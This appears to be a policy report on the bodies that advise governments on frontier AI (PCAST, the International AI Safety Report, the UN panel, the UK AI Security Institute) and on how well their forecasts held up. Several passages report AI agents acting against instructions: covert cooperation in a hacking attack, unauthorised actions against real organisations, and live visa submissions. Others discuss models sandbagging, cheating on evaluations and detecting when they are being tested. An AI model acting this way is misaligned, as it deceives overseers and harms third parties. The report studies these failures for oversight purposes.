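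The White House said in March that it would name more members soon. Nine seats were left, because the two co-chairs, both presidential advisers, count towards the limit of 24. Even if academics filled all nine, executives and investors would hold half of the 24 seats.

The balance of this council matters more than it used to because the government has fewer other outside scientists to ask. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026), an NPR report, found that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since Trump returned to office.

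### The report for the Super Intelligence Force

PCAST got its first publicly known assignment on frontier AI in October 2026. On 4 October, about a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no legal authority or budget of its own. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and previously managing partner of Andreessen's investment firm.

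The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk in three areas, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), which broke the news:

- cyber security and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

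The Force itself has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement, as in Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), or on 12 February if it runs from the first meeting, as in The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Neither the White House nor the press has given a separate date for the PCAST report, but it would have to arrive some weeks before the Force's to be of much use. No PCAST report had appeared publicly by early December, 51 days after the meeting.

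The council is better suited to some of these subjects than others. Oracle, Google and Dell all have to defend large computer networks, so their people know a good deal about cyber security. The 13 members include no specialist in infectious disease, a serious gap in a group asked about biosecurity. The executive order lets the co-chairs set up technical advisory groups and seek security clearances for members, so PCAST can bring in expertise it lacks. It has no laboratory, so for test evidence it would have to rely on companies or on the federal testing centre, whose staff the White House has asked to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

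"Model control and accountability" is the most delicate of the three because it concerns what AI companies must answer for. The Force had just dealt with such a case, in which Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If PCAST answers the questions of how fast companies must report, to whom, and what happens if they don't, Google and Meta will have had a say in rules that bind them.

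*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg.

### Should executives sit on these councils?

The argument for appointing executives is that they know what is coming. Huang, for instance, takes orders for chips that customers will install a year or more later. If those orders triple, somebody is planning to train much larger models, and he could warn the president before those models exist. Executives can also tell officials which rules a company could follow in practice. David Sacks, the investor Trump named co-chair of PCAST, told Fox Business (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*) that the president wanted "to keep the pedal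 to the metal on everything tech". A council of chief executives suits that aim well.

However, this council lacks some of the people the argument depends on. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Trump left out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Nobody from Anthropic is on the council either. Of the three companies with the strongest public models in December 2026, only Google has a member.

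Executives are also unlikely to share what they know at a council meeting. Huang's and Su's companies sell competing chips, and Brin's and Zuckerberg's build competing AI models. None of them will describe an unreleased product in front of a rival, especially at an open meeting with minutes. Their companies are publicly traded, so a careless remark could also break securities law. A president who wants this kind of knowledge would probably learn more by talking to each of them alone.

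The earlier bodies offer little evidence that industry knowledge helps advisers predict AI progress. The 2016 officials consulted the private sector and reported that general AI was "at least decades" away. Schmidt's commission, which included senior people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, gave no dates for what language models would be able to do. Both bodies may have had better information in private. Academics also took part in both, so replacing the executives with professors would not by itself have fixed the forecasts.

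The case against executives is that they advise on rules that would apply to their own companies. This matters even if they are honest, because a chief executive who has spent years thinking that testing slows down good products will advise against compulsory testing. Rivalry between members is only a partial safeguard. Nvidia and Google may disagree about chip exports, but every company on the council would rather not be liable for what its customers do with AI. Where the members do want strict rules, these may fall mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't on the council to object. Stigler's followers worried about this use of regulation.

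In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board with a somewhat broader mix of members. Thirteen, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Huang and Su, ran companies. The other nine included civil rights leaders, researchers and two elected officials. That November, the department published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure that it had developed with the board. Two months later, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, too soon for anyone to judge whether the broader mix worked.

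It would be better if executives gave evidence and people with no stake in the recommendations wrote them. PCAST could do part of this under its present rules. A technical group of outside specialists could draft the chapter on model control, and PCAST could publish their names and interests with it. The full council would still have to approve the chapter, so the specialists would also need the right to publish their draft.

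## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The *International AI Safety Report* already divides the work much as PCAST could. AI companies comment on drafts, but most of the writers work elsewhere. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU's scientific panel and co-chairs a newer panel at the UN.

### Who writes the report and who has the last word

The countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned it. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, shares the work. In the foreword to the interim version, *International Scientific Report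 on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Governments have chosen very different kinds of people. The panel listed in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), includes Canada's chief science adviser, an official from the US Commerce Department, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, for Japan, someone from Sony.

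The United States has since dropped off the list. The panel still included 30 countries in November 2025, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had nominees from 29 countries, and the US was not among them. American researchers still helped write the report and American companies still commented on it, so the report mainly lost a direct route into the US government.

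More than 30 people write the text, most of them from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) first sent early drafts to outside specialists. They then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Eighteen companies commented, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, so the governments that chose the nominees could not veto any of the text. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the result.

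At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists write the long assessments, but government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved every line can't easily disown the summary later.

Without such a negotiation, the International AI Safety Report can leave disagreements unresolved. The interim version ended with a separate section for differing views. The full editions have no such section and describe disputes in the main text, usually by saying that some experts think one thing and others another. A minister learns from this that a dispute exists, but not how many experts are on each side or which side knows the subject better.

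### Why a yearly report was not enough

| Edition | Published | Main subject | AI summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | The same, in more depth | Paris |
| First key update | October 2025 | New abilities and what they mean for risk | None |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | None |
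| Second full report | February 2026 | Risks that arise with the most capable models | New Delhi |

The full reports come out on dates set by the diplomatic calendar, while companies release models whenever they are ready. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving far too fast for one report a year. The key updates are shorter and each covers a few developments, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

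Even so, the first of these updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out eight and a half months after the January report. In the meantime, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The updates reached officials at least in Australia, where the industry department published *Second key update* (2025) on its website.

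### The o3 results

The first full report was partly out of date before readers saw it. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, and fifteen days later OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that o3 had done far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

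The note was a sensible fix, and Bengio was open about his surprise. But OpenAI had produced the results itself. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems, earlier models had solved under 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The research group Epoch AI had made the test with OpenAI's funding, and some Epoch AI staff helped write the safety report. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power in December, and the released version was not identical. Epoch AI measured about 25% for GPT-5, which came out in August. Bengio was right that a jump was under way, but OpenAI reported its figure several months before the public could use a model that matched it.

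### Checking the statements against events

The main forecast in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report was that AI progress over the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". No outcome could have proved this wrong, though some of the report's other statements were more specific.

| Edition | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | If trends continue, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the compute of 2023's largest | Unclear, because developers rarely publish the figure |
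| February 2026 | AI cannot yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Out of date by July 2026 |
| February 2026 | AI cannot solve maths problems that need novel insight | Out of date within the year |
| February 2026 | If trends continue, AI will complete software tasks lasting hours by 2027 and days by 2030 | Too slow |
| February 2026 | Studies suggest AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone | Probably too strong for the models of the time |

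The compute forecast extends a trend in which training compute grew about fourfold a year, enough to multiply it by 64 (4^3) over three years. The writers also expected training methods to become 3 to 20 times more efficient. Combined with the forecast's range for compute, this implies an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. Even a precise figure would have been only a proxy for ability, like the EU's compute threshold.

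The 2026 edition also gives inconsistent figures for the possible growth in compute by 2030. Its key points give 125-fold, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. At the report's figure of fivefold growth a year, compute would grow 125-fold in three years and roughly 3,000-fold in five. An official who reads only the key points will expect far less growth.

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report fairly described the public evidence on AI hacking at the time, but none told officials when to expect the next advance. The May 2024 edition found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. The January 2025 edition described systems that could do hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. The February 2026 edition cited an attack in which AI had done 80–90% of the work, but noted that models still lost track during long operations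 and needed people at critical points. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, after what Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #79* as covert cooperation among the agents. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had launched coordinated attacks autonomously and against instructions.

The statement about maths also described the present. It may well have been right when the writers stopped collecting evidence at the end of November 2025. But an official who still relied on it in the autumn of 2026 would have been badly misinformed, given the theorems AI had proved by then.

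The software forecast was too slow. In late 2025 the best systems could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that length had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would have reached eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months, in the spring of 2028. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" may mean less than 80% of the time, but progress was still much faster than the trend. The researchers who measured the trend had suggested in 2025 that it might have sped up in 2024, but the forecast used the slower long-run average.

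The writers seem to have made the opposite mistake about biological weapons. Their evidence that AI helps substantially included an Anthropic test that used proxy tasks for acquiring such a weapon, though they said larger studies were needed. Later that month, the research group Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some of the novices had AI and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the others completed the whole series, and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. Good advice may also improve a written plan more than it improves laboratory work.

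The overstatements about o3's maths and about biological weapons both relied on tests by AI companies. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that evidence from companies can make officials worry too much as well as too little.

Unlike the scenarios from the UK's Government Office for Science, the 2026 edition also includes forecasts with probabilities, which anyone can later score for accuracy. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with good forecasting records. The same chapter has four OECD scenarios for 2030 without probabilities, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The stalled scenario, in which gains run into fundamental limits after 2025, already looks very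 unlikely.

### Too speculative, or too mild?

Some critics think that reports like this give too much weight to dangers nobody has observed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Both worked on the safety report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer, so the sceptical view was represented. But the 2026 edition strengthened the criticism by narrowing its scope to emerging risks and dropping the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, although those harms were better documented.

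Bengio and colleagues reply that policymakers most need help where the science is least developed, that the UN panel covers the wider effects, and that including a risk does not mean it is likely. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the 2026 launch, Bengio also said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception, cheating and models that recognise when someone is testing them. That is a good answer for those behaviours, and later events have strengthened it, but it does much less to settle how likely extinction is.

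Others think the report is too mild. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its senior advisers, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years. The report gives no such figure. It says that some experts find a permanent loss of human control over AI plausible and others do not, and that current systems lack the abilities it would require. This wording is compatible with both a 1% risk and a 20% risk, for which a government might prepare very differently.

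In its defence, the International AI Safety Report says that it summarises evidence and leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself, and told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat. The contrast suggests that the other contributors restrain him, which makes the report more credible to sceptics but may remove warnings that deserve attention. He is also not neutral, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to develop what it considers safer AI.

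### How much comes from the companies

The report relies on AI companies for much of its evidence about misuse, and it marks sources from these companies with an asterisk. It cites only sources from AI companies when it describes the extra safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in case their models could help someone make a biological weapon. It also cites only such sources for the statement that hackers linked to governments use AI to improve their methods.

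The International AI Safety Report acknowledges this weakness, saying that reports of attacks rarely show whether AI caused an increase in attacks. It had few other sources, because usually only the company that runs a model can see who is misusing it. Marking a source with an asterisk warns readers about it but doesn't provide an independent measurement.

The companies' comments on drafts are harder to assess because the acknowledgements name the companies but do not list the changes they requested. The climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could check whether a company such as OpenAI had softened a paragraph about itself.

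### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on non-military AI each year without prescribing policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them for three years, beginning on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

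Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The rules exclude UN employees but not people who work for AI companies. Disclosure therefore matters more than it does for the EU's panel, which has stricter rules.

The appointments, which included two Americans, passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that governing AI was not the UN's business.

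The panel first met on 3 March and published its first report on 1 July, five days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said that humanity would miss the promised gains if it stayed on its present course. The panel's 40 members had only four months to cover seven areas, ranging from the science of AI to farming, human rights and child safety.

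The central warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The warning came a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and was right about the direction, but it specified no particular ability or date, so it deserves little credit for foresight.

The panel's summary also discusses the evidence dilemma, but it mentions only the risk that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It omits the risk of acting too early, which the safety report includes. The similarity between the two is not surprising, since Bengio leads one body and co-leads the other. If both bodies and the EU's panel give the same warning, governments should not count it as three independent opinions.

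The panel plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects. Its next annual report is due ten months after the first, for a conference in New York in May 2027, so any urgent news before then will have to go in the briefs.

The panel's political support is less secure than the February vote suggests. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific freedom with political legitimacy. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the US and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции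 по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia proposed the draft, which supports the work of the panel and the UN conferences. European governments had backed the panel's appointment in February, so they were probably objecting to the text or its sponsor rather than to the scientists.

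## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute gathers its own evidence by testing models, while Bengio's report and the UN panel summarise other people's. The institute also hosts the secretariat for Bengio's report. Most of what it tells ministers stays private, but on 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of a letter from it aloud to a committee of MPs.

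### From a taskforce to the prime minister's own office

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of model behind it. That June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth later wrote on the AI Security Institute's blog that the science department had just one AI researcher when he arrived. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) records evidence he gave on 12 September as chair of what was by then the "Frontier AI Taskforce". Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the summit that November.

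*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, sets out the aim of ensuring that progress in AI does not catch the UK and the world "off guard". This aim is close to the test of foresight that this report applies to the other channels.

The institute grew quickly by civil service standards.

| Date | AI researchers and other technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1, in the whole department |
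| Early 2024 | About 24 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 |
| June 2026 | More than 100 |

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute said its researchers had more than 165 years of combined experience, an average of about seven years each. Several of the most senior came from AI companies.

In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, added work on crime and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 it moved the institute from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The move shortened the route to the prime minister but also put the testers in the office that runs the AI Taskforce, so a bad test result may now delay a programme their colleagues are trying to deliver.

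By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but this money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute pays more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills. The top figure was about $190,000, while the EU's AI Office was offering at most $120,000. Leading AI companies pay far more than either, so the institute also has to attract people with the work itself, which includes testing unreleased models from several competing companies.

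### How a test becomes advice

To test a model, the AI Security Institute first needs access to it. The institute said in October 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. A company may provide a version before release, sometimes with safety filters switched off. Testing without the filters matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

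Next, the testers usually choose a harm, work out what a person would have to do to cause it, and write a test for each difficult step. The AI Security Institute said in November 2024 that its tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, and that they had taken thousands of hours to build. Some are questions whose answers a computer can mark. These take few resources to run, but knowing how to do something is different from doing it, so the institute also gives models long practical tasks and runs studies in which people use AI to attempt something difficult.

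A score of 60% is hard for a minister to interpret, so the institute asks human experts to attempt the same questions, or estimates how long a task would take them. It can then tell officials that a model answers certain biology questions better than people with doctorates do. The result depends on which experts the institute chooses and on the time and reference material they have, since a virologist with an afternoon and a good library is harder for a model to beat than a chemist with twenty minutes.

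Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, and let it work for longer and try again. This can take more skill than writing the test. In November 2024 the institute offered to pay outsiders who could build better tools for testing models as agents, and in July 2025 it published a protocol for elicitation experiments.

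The institute sends the results to the company, which decides what to do about them and can fix weaknesses before release. In 2025, for example, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on flaws in the safeguards of its ChatGPT agent.

The institute also briefs ministers, which means condensing dozens of scores into a page on what a model can do, how sure the testers are and what the government might do about it. For a time the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying result could reach Downing Street through one person. This was quick, but it meant that the person explaining the tests to the prime minister had also helped to run them.

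Outsiders can examine the early steps, such as testing, much better than the last one, briefing ministers. The tests were also mostly private at first, and the institute had published only two detailed evaluations when Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared. It has published many more since, but its briefings to ministers remain almost entirely private.

### Why a model can do more than its score suggests

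If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on its capabilities. Failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do. A model that succeeds at a task 26% of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in 20, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. An attacker who used it to try the task 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

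Evaluators usually limit how much computing power a model may use on a task, partly to save money. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that raising the limit changed how capable agents seemed, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the best models appeared to improve. If a briefing leaves out the limit, a minister could be misinformed about both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

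A model may also detect signs that it is being tested. If it has learned that a high score on a dangerous task leads to restrictions, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of its behaviour, it could act more carefully than it would elsewhere. Either would lead officials to underestimate the model's risks.

In April 2026 the institute described an experiment in which it put an open-source AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent found clues that let it identify the institute by name, infer who one of its human operators was and reconstruct a timeline of some of the institute's research.

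Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is hard to detect. In a study published in December 2025, one team trained several models, some of them to sandbag, and another team tried ten ways of identifying those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in the same month that models could sandbag when told to, but that the institute had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously in its tests.

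Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds the answer in a forgotten file passes without doing the task, though finding the file shows a different worrying skill. A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability only if someone has read the record of what the model did.

### What the Trends Report found

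The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests and more than 30 models. It was the institute's first public attempt to show trends across its whole range of work. These are some of its main results outside cyber security:

| Subject | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5% success in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
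| Open-ended chemistry and biology questions | First matched experts with doctorates in 2024 | Up to 60% better than those experts in 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The institute also found that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as novices with only the internet. But the Active Site trial found no significant advantage from AI in laboratory work, so officials would be wrong to use the planning result to estimate how many people could now carry out the procedure.

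The report found that about a third of people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. In persuasion experiments, the models that changed people's minds most also tended to make more false claims.

Some results in the table support a forecast better than others, though none is itself a forecast. The institute gave a doubling time for its hacking trend, which readers could extrapolate, although later models beat the trend. A success rate is harder to extrapolate because it cannot exceed 100%, but one way is to convert it to odds. The odds of success on the self-copying test rose from 1:19 to 3:2, an increase of about 28 times. The same increase over the next two years would bring them to about 43:1, or a 98% success rate. By then the test would be nearly useless, because a model slightly better than the test required would score almost the same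 as one that was vastly better.

The improvement in safeguards was probably the easiest result to misread, because a minister could have concluded that protections were becoming 40 times stronger every six months. The result was measured in hours of expert effort, which was a good measure of difficulty only while experts did the work by hand. In February 2026, two months later, the institute published an automated way of breaking even the best-defended systems.

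Every system in the report had exploitable weaknesses, as did the 22 unnamed models in an earlier exercise. Raconteur reported that the earlier exercise produced about 62,000 harmful behaviours from 1.8 million attempts, or one success in 29. That low rate is not reassuring, because attackers can try repeatedly.

The report's evidence that models were getting better at programming was useful to a minister wondering when AI would speed up its own development, but the report did not give a date.

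### Testing by permission

The institute has no legal power to demand a model. At the 2023 summit, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not given the institute access to models before release. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, and ministers talked of putting the institute on a legal footing. The institute still relies on agreements with companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Foreign governments can also disrupt these agreements, as happened in 2026 when the White House put a hold on access to American models.

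Unlike the UK institute, the EU's AI Office can compel access and impose fines, but it has far fewer people who can test a frontier model.

There is a reasonable case for the British arrangement. Engineers speak more freely to people who cannot fine their employer, and companies get expert testing at public expense. The institute has a reason to keep the companies' goodwill, but it has still published unfavourable findings about their models. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

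Voluntary access is weakest when it matters most, because a company that expects a terrible result has more to lose by inviting testers in. It can delay, provide a restricted version of its model or give them only four days. Outsiders would see only a missing evaluation, which could have many innocent explanations. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. A power to compel access that ministers rarely used would probably strengthen the institute's position without turning every meeting into a legal negotiation.

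### The July incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, published a week later, the institute had been running a hacking challenge with several models. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

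The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. On 1 October, the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. For about two months, the government had no new results from the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous jump in hacking ability.

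The incident was embarrassing for a body that studies how to keep AI under control, but the institute deserves credit for quickly giving a public account of it. The incident also gave staff first-hand evidence of AI agents exceeding their instructions, which few official advisers have, so they didn't have to rely on a company to tell them this could happen.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham in a letter dated on a Sunday. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when the government set up the institute. The day before, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked both what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do.

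On the Monday, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the MPs who chair other committees. One of its members, Liam Byrne, published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read out two passages from De Zoete and Burnikell's four pages and promised to release the rest that afternoon. All four pages went online within hours, at his request.

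The first passage said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called the extent "highly uncertain", including whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, the directors gave their main judgment. Though again "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and added that this could cause significant harm.

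*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) quotes another part of the letter, in which the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the letter also covered the accelerating growth in hacking ability.

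The advice came to sound more certain as it was passed on. Between the two passages, Burnham remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to the letter, but Byrne's transcript attributes them to him. Burnham's office then said that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That was an overstatement, because "AI 2027", a widely read scenario from April 2025, had described AI taking over much of AI research within about two years. In a single day, a judgment that its authors had twice called highly uncertain became part of a statement that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

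Burnham may have had good reasons for the stronger language. He told MPs that his intervention came from the institute and from conversations with other leaders and the leading companies, including Anthropic. He said of people in the companies that "even they are becoming worried". The letter was the only one of these sources that the public could read.

He proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, whose presidency the UK takes over for 2027:

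- people keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and that evening he wrote to the Liaison Committee about AI (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

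### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

Progress that is twice as fast makes a large difference to a government. If an ability that had been doubling every four months now doubles every two, it grows 64-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. But the finding covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success. Models could improve at these much faster than at choosing research questions or noticing that a promising result is wrong.

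Readers also have to trust METR on much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which Byrne raised with Burnham. A company may reasonably want to keep such material from competitors, but that is no reason to keep it from a government institute with security-cleared staff. The institute would be the obvious body to check whether METR's conclusion follows from the redacted material.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement appeared in a filing for its stock market flotation. Investors like to hear that a company is accelerating, which gives it a reason to exaggerate, but a company that misleads them in such a filing can be sued.

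In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed one model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

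Both companies could be right about themselves. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 70 + 3 = 73% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster. If AI then makes the remaining work three times faster, the total falls to about 26% of the original time, and the project goes almost four times faster. A company could therefore automate nearly all its programming and see little speedup, then speed up sharply once AI became useful for designing and interpreting experiments.

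AI could still be helping when the index is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at the same rate.

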